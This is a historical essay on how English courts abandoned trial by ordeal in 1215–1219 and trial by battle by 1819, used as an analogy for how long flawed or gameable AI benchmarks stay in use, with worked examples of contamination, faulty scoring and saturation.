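# How long trial by ordeal and trial by battle survived in English law, and what that suggests for retiring gameable AI benchmarks

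## What were the English ordeals, and what is a gameable AI benchmark?

Trial by ordeal decided criminal cases by a physical test, such as carrying hot iron, whose result people read as the judgment of God. English courts used it from Anglo-Saxon times until the early thirteenth century. They also used trial by battle, sworn oaths and juries. Each was a mode of proof, a procedure that a court accepts as settling a disputed question. A medieval defendant who came through the proof had usually won the case, whereas a modern judge or jury may disbelieve a witness's evidence.

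Developers of artificial intelligence compare their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and advertise the results. Regulators also use benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models count as a systemic risk under the European Union's AI Act. Doubts about benchmarks have grown along with their influence. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks, more than half of them from 2023 or later.

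### When a court turned to an ordeal

English courts used the ordeal as a last resort. In *Ordeals*, the economist Peter Leeson quotes a twelfth-century English rule that barred the hot iron "except where the naked truth cannot otherwise be explored". If the defendant confessed, or reliable witnesses spoke against him, the court convicted him without an ordeal. In harder cases, it often let him clear himself by swearing an oath, alone or with supporters. But courts refused the oaths of foreigners, known perjurers, people of bad reputation and the unfree, who made up much of the population, so the ordeal was the only way left to try them.

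Henry II made the practice more regular. The Ames Foundation's *The Assizes of Clarendon and Northampton* reprints translations of his two main enactments on crime, from 1166 and 1176. Under the first, twelve lawful men from each hundred (a division of a county) and four from each vill (a village or township) told the king's officers on oath whom the neighbourhood accused or strongly suspected of robbery, murder or theft, or of sheltering anyone who had committed these crimes. The suspect swore that he had done none of this since Henry became king, and went to the ordeal of water. A man had no right to the ordeal if he had a bad reputation and the officers caught him with stolen goods, or if he had confessed before lawful witnesses and later changed his story.

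A man who passed the ordeal could still be exiled. In 1166 Henry ordered men of bad reputation who had passed to leave the country, giving them eight days to cross the sea, or longer if the wind was against them. Under the more exact 1176 text, a man who failed lost his right hand and a foot and went into exile, while one who passed found sureties and stayed at home. But if the common report of the county charged him with murder or some other serious felony, he had forty days to leave even though he had passed.

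Courts used these procedures in practice. The Library of Congress (2022) reports that the Pipe Rolls, the royal exchequer's yearly accounts, list more than twenty cold water ordeals for 1166 alone.

### The hot iron and the cold water, step by step

The most detailed English instructions are older than Henry's reign. Monk translates one set in *Æthelstan's Grately Code, c.926-c.930*, and *Anonymous Dooms*, a pair of short laws probably also from Æthelstan's reign, contains another. Only one manuscript preserves the complete Grately Code in its original Old English. Stanford University's *Rochester, Cathedral Library, A. 3. 5* dates that manuscript to the time of Bishop Ernulf, between 1115 and 1124. Twelfth-century clerics therefore still thought the text worth copying, but this doesn't prove that every court followed every detail.

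Preparation took three days. The accused went to the priest who would consecrate the ordeal, lived on bread, water, salt and vegetables, and attended mass each day. On the day of the ordeal he took communion and swore that he was innocent.

In the ordeal of hot iron, only the priest and the accused went into the church while the fire heated the iron. Someone measured nine feet from a post, using the accused man's own feet. Equal numbers of men from each side, at most twelve, then came in fasting and stood along the church, and the priest sprinkled them with holy water. He also blessed the iron "for the discerning of the right judgment of God", as translated in the Medieval Sourcebook's *Ordeal Formuals*. Nobody could build up the fire once the consecration had begun. The iron lay on the embers until the last prayer and was then placed on the post. The accused picked it up in his bare hand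 and carried it the nine feet. It weighed one pound in an ordinary case and three pounds in a grave one, such as treachery to a lord.

His hand then stayed under a sealed wrapping until the third day. He was cleared if the wound was clean and convicted if it had festered.

The cold water ordeal needed less equipment. Hill (2014), in *The Weight of Love and the Anglo-Saxon Cold Water Ordeals*, translates the text of a ritual in which the accused stripped, kissed the gospel and the cross, and was sprinkled with holy water. He then went into the water bound, with helpers holding him on a rope, and was judged innocent if he sank and guilty if he floated. Mulholland, in *trial by ordeal*, notes that courts used this form particularly for villeins, the unfree peasants.

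The priests had more than one explanation for why the guilty would float. According to one formula, the water that had received a man in baptism would refuse him if he was guilty. The prayers that Hill studied instead described goodness as heavy, so a body without it would float.

How far a man had to sink depended on the rule. Æthelstan required one and a half ells of rope, roughly 1.7 metres if Monk's estimate of the ell is right. The BBC's *Trial by ordeal*, which draws on the historians Will Eves and John Hudson, describes a much shallower mark, a knot in the rope a "long hair's length" from the body. At that depth the men on the bank could pull him out before he drowned. Eves also points out that both tests left a lot of room for judgement. The people who decided whether a wound was festering, or how deep a thrashing man had gone, often already had a view of the defendant.

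### Battle, oath and jury

Trial by battle, also called wager of battle, was a regulated fight between the parties or their champions, and the winning side won the case. The Normans brought it to England. In criminal law it was used in appeals, a term that then meant private prosecutions by the victim or next of kin rather than reviews by a higher court.

In wager of law, or compurgation, a defendant proved his case by swearing an oath, supported by a set number of oath-helpers. The helpers swore that his oath was good rather than testifying to what they had seen. Under Æthelstan's laws, a man facing a grave charge needed three times as many helpers, and he faced the ordeal if he could not find them.

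A jury was a group of local men who answered a question on oath. The juries of 1166 only accused people of crimes. In 1215 the Church forbade priests to take part in ordeals, and the trial jury, whose verdict decided guilt, then replaced them.

### What a benchmark score can and cannot show

Eriksson and colleagues adopt a definition of a benchmark as a set of test data and a metric, which usually reduces a model's performance to one number. Real benchmarks can be elaborate. In SWE-bench, for example, models repair faults in real software. But a small invented benchmark is enough to show how they go wrong.

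Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions on tax law. Each has four options, A to D, and a program gives one point for each correct answer, so a model that gets 60 right scores 60. Readers care about that score mainly as a sign of how the model would do on other tax questions, but that inference can be wrong.

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. Suppose 20 of the 100 answers leaked onto a website, and the first of two models trained on that website and memorised them. This model gets 60 per cent of unseen tax questions right, so it scores 20 out of 20 on the leaked questions and 48 out of 80 on the rest, a total of 68. The second model never saw the leak and gets 65 per cent of unseen questions right, so it scores 65 and ranks below the first model despite being better at questions neither has seen.

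The general rule is short. If *a* is the share of unseen questions that a model gets right, and *c* is the share of the test that it has memorised, then

score = *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*

and the unearned part is *c*(1 − *a*). With *c* at 0.2, a model that would honestly score 60 gains 8 points, while one that would honestly score 90 gains only 2. A leak helps weak models most and so squeezes the field together. Anyone who knows which 20 answers leaked can mark the other 80 alone and recover the true figure, since 48 out of 80 is 60 per cent. The difficulty in practice is finding out, because outsiders can seldom inspect the training data.

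A bad marking rule can distort scores more than a leak. If the program awards a point whenever a reply contains the correct letter, a model that answers 50 questions correctly and replies "A, B, C or D" to the other 50 scores 100.

Marking errors can also lower a model's score. If the answer key is wrong on 10 of 100 questions, a model that knows tax law perfectly scores 90. A score of 95 on that test should worry people, because a model can reach it only by giving the key's wrong answer to at least five questions.

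Discussions of bad benchmarks often confuse three defects. A benchmark is gameable if a model can get a high score without the ability that the test's makers want to measure. The leak and the letter search both make the tax test gameable. A benchmark is saturated if the best models all score so close to the ceiling that the test can no longer distinguish them. If five models score 97 or 98 on 100 questions, the standard error of each score is about 1.6 points, so a one-point gap is too small to show which model is better. All five may still know tax law thoroughly. A benchmark is wrongly marked if it gives or withholds points in error. Some marking errors make cheating possible, as the letter search does, while others only lower the scores of good models, as the faulty key does.

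The defects also need different repairs. Harder questions address saturation but don't remove the letter search, and correcting the key restores the lost points without fixing leaked answers. Observers can also easily mistake one defect for another. If the key is wrong on 10 questions, good models will bunch just below 90, and an observer may conclude that progress has stalled.

Some of the old modes of proof were gameable too. In trial by battle, a rich litigant could hire a better fighter, whether or not he was in the right. Hudson told the BBC that medieval people saw this as clearly as people do now.

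Goodhart's law is a well-known rule of thumb about why people game tests. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. The popular version of the law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Developers treat AI benchmarks as targets. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on one benchmark, a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI. Spending money on a test is not cheating, but it gives some idea of how much a developer values a high score.

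### Three dates, and why they matter

How long a flawed test lasted depends on where we start and stop counting, and three dates matter most.

The discredit date is when the first substantial public demonstration appears that a test does not do what people rely on it to do. Working use ends when people stop relying on the test to decide cases or support claims, even if it remains available. Formal retirement occurs when the test's owner, a user or a lawmaker explicitly ends its standing. The retirement lag is the time from the discredit date to either of these end points, and a figure for it means little unless the writer says which.

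In a hypothetical history of the tax benchmark, its makers publish it in January 2020. In March 2022 researchers identify the 20 leaked answers and show how far those answers have moved the scores. The last major developer to cite the benchmark in a product launch does so in September 2023. In June 2025 the makers withdraw it with a notice on their website.

| Counting from | Counting to | Length |
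|---|---|---|
| Publication | Formal retirement | 65 months |
| Publication | End of working use | 44 months |
| Discredit date | Formal retirement | 39 months |
| Discredit date | End of working use | 18 months |

All four figures are correct, so a writer could quote 65 months to argue that the field is slow to drop bad tests, or 18 to argue that it corrects itself. Only the last two rows are retirement lags, because nobody had publicly shown a flaw during the first 26 months.

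In real cases, the owner may withdraw a test while developers are still citing it, which reverses the order of the last two dates. If nobody ever withdraws the test, the lag to formal retirement can only be given as a minimum, which grows each year. Choosing the discredit date also takes judgement. If a blogger had found three leaked questions in October 2021, they would have changed any score by three points at most, which is hardly a substantial showing. A researcher who counted the discovery anyway would add five months to both lags.

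Trial by ordeal lasted four years in England after the Church banned it in 1215, a period often contrasted with the six centuries for which trial by battle stayed lawful. Battle was abolished in 1819, the year after a defendant successfully claimed it. But the BBC notes that its use had dwindled long before, so the date of its formal abolition is little guide to when people stopped relying on it. The four years may not start from when ordeal was discredited either, since a ban can come long after the first serious public doubts.

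Once someone has publicly shown that a test does not do its job, how long do other people keep relying on it, and what makes them stop? Does the way English courts gave up trial by ordeal and trial by battle help predict how long a flawed AI benchmark will stay in use?

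## How did trial by fire and water end within four years of 1215?

The ordeals of fire and water had critics long before the Church turned against them. In the best-known English story, told by the early twelfth-century Canterbury monk Eadmer, King William Rufus (reigned 1087–1100) made about fifty men accused of taking his deer carry the hot iron. On the third day, none of them had a burnt hand. Rufus angrily swore that in future such men would answer to his judgment instead of God's, which people could bend as they liked.

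Eadmer disliked Rufus and told the story to show his impiety, so he may have made the king's words sharper than they were. The result was odd, because even if each man had a nine in ten chance of passing, independently of the others, all fifty would pass only about once in 200 such trials. But a perfect test would also have cleared fifty innocent men, and Rufus's anger made sense only if he already felt sure of their guilt. He was also willing to use the iron when it suited him. *The Intellectual Preparation for the Canon of 1215 against Ordeals* (Baldwin, 1961) mentions that he wanted Hildebert, the bishop of Le Mans, to undergo it.

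Henry II's view of the ordeal is harder to determine. Historians often take his exile of disreputable men who had passed the ordeal of water as a sign that he distrusted it, as Anand (2005) notes in *The Origins, Early History and Evolution of the English Criminal Trial Jury*, though Robert Bartlett disagrees. Other clauses in *The Assize of Clarendon (1166)* fit Bartlett's view better. Henry sent to the water not only people accused by juries but also any man of ordinary reputation who was found with stolen goods and could not account for them. He would hardly have used the test so widely if he had thought it worthless. He may have exiled the men because he thought that someone could be innocent of the crimes charged and still be a danger to his neighbours.

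### The case against the ordeal

The Church had never settled whether to allow trial by fire and water. Pope Stephen V condemned the hot iron and the water between 886 and 889, although he mistook them for tortures meant to produce a confession. In 895 a church council at Tribur, in Germany, assigned both tests to unfree defendants. Around 1140 Gratian, a church lawyer at Bologna, collected rulings for and against them in the *Decretum*, which became the standard textbook of church law.

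The fullest attack came from Peter the Chanter, a theologian who lectured in Paris from about 1170 and was chanter at Notre Dame. Baldwin reconstructs his case mainly from a work of moral theology from 1191 or 1192. Peter started from the biblical command not to tempt God, that is, not to demand that God prove himself. Courts that used the ordeal were routinely demanding miracles. Defenders could cite the Book of Numbers, where a priest gives bitter water to a wife suspected of adultery, but Peter regarded this as a special concession that set no precedent.

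Peter also argued from experience. According to Deuteronomy, a man who predicts something in God's name is a fraud if it doesn't happen. Peter held ordeals to the same standard and collected cases in which they had given the wrong result. In one, two English pilgrims left Jerusalem together, but one went by way of the shrine of Saint James at Compostela. The other reached home alone, and his companion's relatives accused him of murder. He failed the water ordeal and was hanged, and soon afterwards the supposed victim came home. In another case, Pope Alexander III made a man accused of stealing a vessel carry the hot iron. The man failed and had to pay for the vessel, which was then found with the real thief.

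If the pilgrim's story is true, the ordeal clearly gave the wrong result, because the supposed murder victim was still alive. But we can't infer an error rate from it, because Peter was looking for failures, and the lives of the saints contained plenty of stories in which the ordeal had worked.

Peter also knew how people gamed the tests. If three men carried the same iron one after another, the last had the best chance, and calluses helped. In the water, a man could learn to blow out his breath so that he sank. One father had to defend his inheritance by putting one of his sons through the water. He privately told Peter that he had tried them all beforehand and found one who was certain to pass. People also disagreed about what counted as sinking. Some required the accused to reach the bottom, others only required him to go under, and a few let his hair stay above the surface.

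Peter asked why, if ordeals worked, the Church did not use them for its own important business, such as proving the faith to unbelievers with a hot iron. He told of a drought at Reims, where the townspeople carried relics around the city for three days but no cloud appeared. The leader of the synagogue then offered to carry the Torah around in the same way, and promised that the Jews would convert if no rain fell within three days. Some Christians were ready to accept, but a scholar named Alberic stopped them because he would not stake the faith on such a trial, though churchmen were evidently willing to stake a defendant's life on one.

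Some church lawyers defended the ordeal by citing Augustine, who had taught that nobody should tempt God while he has rational means at hand. They concluded that a court could use the ordeal when it had no other evidence. Other defenders appealed to custom, said that the ordeal deterred terrible crimes, or wanted to keep it only for the unfree.

Between 1204 and 1207, Peter's student Robert of Courson described the hardest case, in which everyone believes a powerful man is guilty of a grave crime such as heresy, but nobody dares to testify against him. If the bishop lets him go, people will suspect a bribe. If the bishop allows him to clear himself by oath, he will easily find enough friends to swear for him. Robert thought the bishop could either hold the man on bread and water until evidence appeared or allow him the ordeal. In support of the ordeal, he cited Alexander III, who had told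 a French bishop to follow the custom of the kingdom.

This is a serious answer to the charge of tempting God, since the court has tried everything else first, but it does not answer the charge of inaccuracy. A test that can hang a man for a murder that never took place helps a court without evidence only if it is right more often than a guess. Huguccio, a church lawyer writing at Bologna in about 1188, answered the argument from custom by comparing the judicial duel with fornication and usury, which were also common. He thought the pope put up with duels in practice, just as the pope put up with prostitutes in Rome.

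Peter and Huguccio were in a minority even among scholars. Baldwin lists thirteen works or writers on church law, from Bologna and France, that made exceptions for some form of ordeal or duel. As late as 1214, Robert of Courson, by then a cardinal preparing for a general council, merely had ordeals moved out of cemeteries and other holy places.

### What the Church forbade in 1215

Pope Innocent III held that council, the Fourth Lateran, in Rome in November 1215. He had studied in Paris while Peter the Chanter was teaching there, and Baldwin thinks Peter and Huguccio probably influenced him. The evidence is circumstantial. Innocent never mentioned Peter directly as pope, and the historian Kenneth Pennington has questioned whether he ever studied under Huguccio. But the council did adopt Peter's approach of taking the clergy out of the procedure.

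The ordeal takes up only part of a sentence in the council's eighteenth canon, or rule. Most of the canon keeps clerics away from bloodshed. They could not pass a death sentence, carry one out, watch an execution or write letters ordering one. Priests, deacons and subdeacons could not perform surgery that involved burning or cutting. In the Medieval Sourcebook's translation, nobody was to "bestow any blessing" in tests by hot or cold water or hot iron. Another translation, *Fourth Council of Lateran*, has "a rite of blessing or consecration". On duels, the council only kept the older prohibitions in force.

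So the council did not forbid royal courts to use ordeals, and it did not find that ordeals gave wrong answers. Pope Honorius III extended the ban to secular law in 1222, after the English government had acted.

By Anand's account, the ordeal fell for two reasons. Scholars had come to expect written authority for church practices, and they found little for this one in the Bible and none in Roman law. They had also come to see it as impious to think a human procedure could compel God to answer. Anand does not attribute the change to a loss of belief in miracles, because bishops still taught that bread and wine became the body and blood of Christ, and people still blamed plagues on sin.

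Confession posed another difficulty. *From Ordeal to Jury* (2015), a chapter in a history of the common law, lists doubt about defendants who had confessed and been absolved among the Church's likely motives. A thief whom God had forgiven might pass the ordeal by water despite his guilt. The same council ordered every adult to confess at least once a year, which must have made such cases more common.

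### Why the test needed a priest

A sheriff could still have lowered a man into a pond, but the priest's rites were what made the ordeal a proof, and the priest often judged the result as well. Without him, a court had nobody with the authority to say what God meant by a burnt hand. Peter had foreseen this and argued that ordeals would be impossible without priests. He would have accepted lasting excommunication rather than bless the iron, even if the whole Church had ordered him to.

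The clergy gave up income by withdrawing. Priests received good fees for ordeals, according to *From Ordeal to Jury*, and a church gained standing from owning an ordeal pit. The ban is therefore hard to explain as clerical self-interest, although the bishops who voted for it were not the parish priests who lost the fees. Trial by battle could go ahead without a blessing, so the Church's disapproval had little effect on it.

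Politics also helped England obey the pope quickly. King John had surrendered England to the pope in 1213 and received it back as the pope's vassal. When John died in October 1216, his heir, Henry III, was nine years old, and the papal legate Guala helped to govern for him. A government in that position was unlikely to look for loopholes in a papal decree.

### The order of 26 January 1219

Civil war interrupted royal justice in the last year of John's reign and the first of Henry III's. The king's judges did not begin another full circuit of the counties until late 1218. They had suspects to deal with, and nobody had told them what should replace the ordeal.

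The royal council answered them on 26 January 1219. It explained that the Roman Church had prohibited the judgment of fire and water, which went further than the strict wording of 1215. It then divided the accused into three classes.

| Accusation | The judges' view of the accused | What the judges should do |
|---|---|---|
| A greater crime, such as murder, robbery or arson | Probably guilty, and likely to do harm even if sent out of the country | Keep him in prison, without danger to life or limb |
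| A middling crime that would once have led to the ordeal | Unlikely to do harm if sent out of the country | Make him swear to leave the realm |
| A lesser crime | Unlikely to do further harm | Release him once he finds sureties for his good behaviour |

These instructions applied only to the current circuit, and the council left the details to the judges' discretion and conscience.

The council's order did not mention a trial jury, although the BBC treats it as the trial jury's origin. Nor did it tell the judges how to decide guilt. They were to sort people by how suspicious and how dangerous they seemed. Two of the three measures, exile and sureties, were familiar because Henry II had already used them for men who had been through the ordeal. The council kept those measures and dropped the ordeal. The third measure, prison, was the weak point because it could hold a suspected murderer for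 the time being but left his case undecided.

The period usually given as four years was closer to three years and two months, from the end of November 1215 to January 1219. English courts probably stopped using the ordeal almost as soon as the ban arrived. The royal courts barely functioned for much of the period, and the ordeal does not reappear in their surviving rolls after John's reign. The government took three years to issue even a stopgap.

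### From accusing jury to trial jury

When the ordeal ended, the judges already had part of a replacement in the jurors' opinion of who was guilty. Juries had been naming suspects since 1166, and had to report every suspicion or risk a fine. Anand, following the legal historian Roger Groot, argues that the jurors then told the judges which suspicions they believed, and that only the people they thought guilty went on to the ordeal. Anand calls this opinion a "medial verdict" because it came between the accusation and the final proof.

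Defendants in private prosecutions had a similar option. Under a procedure from Henry II's time, a man could ask a jury whether his accuser was acting out of hatred and spite. If the jurors said yes, he did not have to fight. McKechnie, in *Magna Carta*, thinks this helped people accept a jury's word on whether an accusation was sound.

Kamali and Green (2018), in *A Crossroads in Criminal Procedure*, date the criminal trial jury to about 1220. No statute created it. In McKechnie's account, judges asked the accused whether he would accept the sworn verdict of a second jury of his neighbours, and that verdict replaced the ordeal. The two juries became firmly separate only much later. Members of the accusing jury often helped decide the case until a statute of 1352 allowed the defendant to object to them.

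Some judges were uneasy about hanging a man on the word of twelve others. *Judicial Records (1220-83)* includes an early case from Spernal, in Warwickshire, in which Agnes, a widow, accused a villein, Thomas, over her husband's death. Twelve jurors found him guilty. The judges then asked twenty-four other knights, who agreed, and Thomas was hanged. The jurors knew enough about him to tell the court that he had gone on working his land after the killing and that nobody had arrested him until the day before the judges arrived.

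The first trial jurors were local men who were expected to know the facts, or at least the reputation of the accused, before they came to court. Like the ordeal, they gave a result without reasons. They also had room to be lenient, as priests had when they inspected a burn. Green (1985), in *Verdict According to Conscience*, finds that medieval juries often shaped their account of the facts to save a defendant from hanging, especially after a sudden, unplanned killing or a theft without violence or housebreaking. Royal officials could not effectively control juries until the sixteenth century.

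### Defendants who refused a jury

Courts had imposed the ordeal on defendants, but they allowed a jury to try a man for felony only if he agreed. For centuries the clerk asked each prisoner how he wished to be tried, and the proper reply was "By God and my country", where "country" meant a jury from the neighbourhood. Perhaps most prisoners thought this a formality, but a few refused to say it.

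Judges in the 1220s had no settled response. Some left the man in prison, and some went ahead without his consent if a large enough jury was convinced of his guilt. In 1275 Edward I ordered that notorious felons who refused a jury should go to a "strong and hard" prison. At first gaolers used hunger, cold and irons. By the early fifteenth century they were laying the prisoner on his back and piling weights on him until he agreed to a trial or died. Lawyers called this *peine forte et dure*, or strong and hard punishment.

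Some people chose to die under the weights because a convicted felon forfeited his goods to the Crown, while a man who died without a conviction could leave them to his family. Margaret Clitherow, a Catholic from York accused of sheltering priests, died this way in 1586 after refusing to plead, apparently so that her children and servants would not have to give evidence.

In 1772, more than 550 years after the order of 1219, Parliament abolished pressing, the worst consequence of making the new trial depend on consent. It told courts to treat a prisoner who refused to plead as convicted, but from 1827 they entered a plea of not guilty for him instead. The ban of 1215 was only partly responsible for the delay, since any later king could have dropped the consent requirement. But the requirement began with judges who had lost one accepted proof and did not feel entitled to force another on the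 accused.

### Confession and torture on the Continent

Continental courts also had to replace the ordeal, but they did so differently. Levy (1999) explains in *The Medieval Origins of Trial by Jury* that until the later twelfth century, courts throughout western Europe used much the same procedures, in which one person accused another. These procedures changed profoundly over the next hundred years. Many continental courts turned to Roman law and the practice of the Church, under which a judge investigated the crime himself.

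The legal historian John Langbein's *Torture and the Law of Proof* (1977) gives the standard account of what happened next. People had seen God's judgment as certain and would not easily accept a man's in its place, so lawyers left the judge as little discretion as they could. He could convict someone of a serious crime only if two eyewitnesses had seen it or the accused confessed, however much circumstantial evidence there was.

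If a neighbour saw a man running from a house with a bloody knife, just before someone found a body inside, a modern jury might well convict him. Under the continental rules the judge could not, because nobody had seen the blow. But the evidence was strong enough to permit torture, and torture could supply the confession needed to convict. The accused was supposed to repeat his confession freely afterwards, but if he took it back, the judge could order more torture. The rule against convicting on such evidence was meant to protect innocent people from a judge's error, but it gave courts a reason to torture them.

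Some lawyers had already proposed that courts acquit the accused when the evidence was incomplete. Azo, who taught Roman law at Bologna in about 1205, reasoned that it was better to let the guilty escape than to punish the innocent. Courts that tried murder and robbery evidently thought this would let too many guilty people go free.

The end of the ordeal was only one cause of judicial torture. Roman law had been spreading through the schools for a century before 1215, and ancient Roman courts had used torture. In England, the Privy Council issued torture warrants in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, mostly for crimes against the state. But ordinary English trials did not need forced confessions, because jurors could convict on whatever persuaded them.

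### Was the ordeal already dying?

Historians disagree about how much the council of 1215 mattered. Paul Hyams, among others, sees the ordeal as already in decline during the twelfth century, as society changed and royal courts found better ways to settle disputes. *From Ordeal to Jury*, by contrast, describes the ordeal as "killed in its prime". Baldwin takes a middle position. He calls the council the beginning of the end for ordeals in Europe, but also sets their decline within a wider move towards rational procedure, including juries and judicial inquiries.

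For England, the evidence favours a sudden end to the ordeal. Henry II had widened its use only half a century earlier, and courts were still ordering it late in John's reign. If judges had already been giving it up, they would have had another method ready by 1219, and the king's council would not have had to tell them to keep suspected murderers in prison for the time being. A general growth of reason should also have weakened trial by battle, but that survived, and unlike the ordeal it did not need a priest.

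If Groot is right about the accusing jury's opinion, the ordeal had become the second of two decisions, after the jury's own, and English courts could lose it without starting again from nothing. That helps to explain why the trial jury appeared so soon after the ban, though it does not show that the ordeal would have ended without the ban.

Baldwin finds that the ban had an immediate effect in England, Normandy and Denmark, but it worked less well elsewhere, and later popes and councils had to keep repeating it. The Italian historian Federico Patetta, in *Le ordalie* (1890), pointed to mentions of the ordeal after 1215. Even Pope Gregory IX (1227–1241) renewed the statutes of the town of Benevento with their provisions for hot iron, water and duels. Such mentions don't prove that ordeals were still used, since a town could keep an old rule in its statutes long after its judges had stopped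 applying it. But popes are unlikely to have kept condemning a practice that nobody followed. In Sicily, the emperor Frederick II banned ordeals himself and called them superstitious and irrational.

How long ordeals took to be retired after they were discredited depends heavily on which critic is credited with discrediting them. Agobard, an archbishop of Lyon who attacked every kind of ordeal, died in 840, 379 years before the order of 1219. Theologians then paid the subject little attention until the late twelfth century. Peter the Chanter has a better claim to being the first to provide substantial evidence that ordeals gave wrong answers, because he gathered cases in which the truth later came out. His work of 1191 or 1192 came about 24 years before the council of 1215 and about 27 years before the order of 1219. The familiar figure of four years counts only from the council to the order.

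In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries people revived the cold water test for suspected witches, this time without priests or royal judges. James VI of Scotland, later James I of England, recommended it in his *Daemonologie* of 1597. English law did not accept it as proof, and anyone who used it could be guilty of murder if the suspect died. In 1751 a crowd near Tring, in Hertfordshire, ducked an elderly woman named Ruth Osborne until she died. A court sentenced one of the ringleaders, Thomas Colley, to hang for it.

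## Why did trial by battle remain lawful until 1819?

Trial by battle remained lawful in England for six centuries after the royal council told its judges to stop using the ordeals of fire and water. For most of that time, hardly anyone fought. Litigants and prosecutors moved to procedures that did not allow battle, and Parliament abolished the right only after a man accused of murder had claimed it in court.

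### Which cases went to battle

Trial by battle was available in disputes over land and in cases of serious crime. In a land case, the claimant sued by writ of right, a royal order that brought the current holder to court to defend his title. In a criminal case, the victim or next of kin brought an appeal of felony. *Trial by Battle in France and England* (Elema, 2012) dates the heyday of trial by battle to between about 1050 and 1350 and finds that poor men fought as well as knights. Women, clergy, Jews, the young, the old and the disabled had various exemptions.

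*Trial by Battle* (Leeson, 2011) describes a land case from 1198, in which Matthew claimed a wood and other land at Ellenthorpe from Ralph of Wicherle and his wife Beatrice. Matthew offered a freeman called Utling to fight for his claim, and the couple offered another freeman, Hugh of Floketon, to fight against it. In such cases, when the judges could not tell who was right, they ordered the champions to fight and set a date.

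Each champion handed the judge a glove with a penny in every finger. Before fighting, he swore that his side's cause was just and that he had no charms hidden on him. The men carried square shields and a weapon like a double-pointed hammer tipped with horn, according to the Lincoln Record Society's *Trial by Battle* (1920). A legal writer of about 1290 said they had to fight with heads, hands and feet bare. The claimant's champion had to kill his opponent or make him say "craven", the word of surrender. The landholder's champion could also win by staying on his feet until the stars came out. A losing champion who survived paid a £3 fine for perjury and could never be a witness again.

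The stakes were higher in an appeal of felony, where the parties normally fought in person. If the defendant lost but survived, the court hanged him on the spot, and not even the king could pardon him. He went free if he won or held out until nightfall. An accuser who was female, under age, over sixty, lame or blind could decline to fight and have a jury decide. The defendant lost his right to battle if he had been caught in the act, had tried to escape from prison, or faced evidence that left no room for denial.

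Trial by battle did not require a priest, because the fighters swore their own oaths and anyone watching could see who had won. Even senior churchmen ignored the Church's prohibitions on duels. In 1276 Thomas de Cantilupe, a bishop of Hereford who later became a saint, agreed to pay Thomas de Bruges 6s. 8d. a year to be his champion.

### Hired champions

In theory, a claimant's champion had to be a witness, not a hired fighter. He swore either that he had seen the claimant's ancestor in possession of the land or that his own dying father had seen it and told him to defend the claim. This rule gave battle some connection with the facts, since at least one fighter was meant to know something about the land.

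The law required a claimant's champion to be a witness, but in practice courts let men who had never seen the land take the oath for money. Leeson cites the historian M. J. Russell, who found no recorded land case in which anyone objected to a champion solely because he was hired. The law dropped the requirement in 1275. It had never applied to the landholder's champion.

Good fighters became well known. In the early thirteenth century William of Copeland worked from Yorkshire to Somerset, and the sight of him could frighten a landholder out of contesting a claim. The abbot of Glastonbury promised Henry of Fernberg £20, with one part due when he pledged to fight, another just before the fight, and the rest if he struck his opponent a single blow. Under his contract, John of Smerill would get £8 for a win and nothing if he failed to land a blow. In 1293 the chapter of Southwell, a church in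 Nottinghamshire, agreed that if a real battle took place it would pay a champion more than £46, enough to cover Thomas de Bruges's retainer for 138 years.

A litigant could also hire several champions to limit his opponent's choice. In 1220 a landholder named Ken hired four, including Copeland, although only one could fight. The abbot of Meaux hired seven in a dispute over fishing rights with the abbot of St Mary's, York, apparently to leave his rival with a second-rate man. Champions also changed sides before a fight if the other party offered enough.

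These contracts come mostly from rich religious houses, which kept good records, so they probably overstate what an ordinary litigant spent. Judges also seem to have barred battle between people of widely different status, which would have prevented some of the worst mismatches. But even between litigants of equal status, such as two abbots, the result depended on money and physical strength. Leeson thinks the system made economic sense as a kind of auction, but he does not suggest that it identified the true owner.

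The terms of the contracts also hint that many fights were never meant to be fought to the end. The Lincoln Record Society notes that in some thirteenth-century cases the champions exchanged no more than a formal blow. Fernberg's last payment was due after one blow, and Southwell's chapter distinguished a real battle from some lesser performance. The parties could use the threat of a fight to reach a settlement, then stage enough of the fight to satisfy the court.

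In criminal cases, the abuse came from approvers, confessed criminals who accused their accomplices and fought them on the Crown's behalf, sometimes for pay, as The Spectator's *Trial by Duel* (1890) mentions. Some approvers won their freedom after five victories, although the authorities hanged others anyway. A man with an even chance in each fight had only a 1 in 32 chance of winning five in a row, so an approver had a strong reason to accuse people he could easily beat, guilty or not.

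### How litigants got away from battle

Henry II's grand assize of 1179 provided the first way to avoid trial by battle. It allowed a landholder sued by writ of right to choose a jury instead. The sheriff picked four knights, who chose twelve others from the neighbourhood, and those twelve declared on oath which party had the better right to the land.

The lawbook *Glanvill*, written about 1187, praised the assize as a royal benefit that spared men "an unexpected and premature death". It also argued that the assize gave better evidence, because battle rested on the word of one witness, the claimant's champion, while the assize needed the oaths of at least twelve men. The assize was quicker too, since the parties could make fewer excuses for not turning up. The writer was close to Henry's government and had reason to flatter its reforms, but the comparison directly criticised battle as a way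 of finding out who owned land.

But only the landholder could choose the assize, so one with a weak title and a strong champion could still insist on a fight. Claimants therefore did better to avoid the writ of right, and Henry's other reforms helped them do so. In the action called novel disseisin, a jury decided only whether the defendant had recently and unjustly put the claimant off the land. This settled who should have possession, which was what most claimants wanted, but left title open. Lawyers later developed writs of entry for challenging a particular flaw in the holder's title. By the seventeenth century they relied mainly on ejectment, in which the claimant pretended to have granted a lease so that a jury could decide whether he had been entitled to grant it.

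According to Laboratorium's *Trial By Battle*, which draws on the legal historian J. H. Baker, actions without a right to battle gradually displaced those that had one. This did not require any judge to rule against battle. Claimants drove the change because they chose the form of action, even though the defendant then chose the method of proof.

A similar shift took place in criminal law. Someone who brought an appeal of felony might have to risk his life in combat. If he left the matter to a public accusation, or indictment, the king became the prosecutor and a jury tried the case, because a defendant could not challenge the king to a fight. Robbery victims still had a strong reason to bring appeals, because they could get their property back that way. In 1819 the attorney general, Sir Samuel Shepherd, told the House of Commons that appeals had been the main way to recover stolen goods,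 and perhaps the only one, until the reign of Henry VIII (1509–1547). After that, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, owners could recover them without an appeal.

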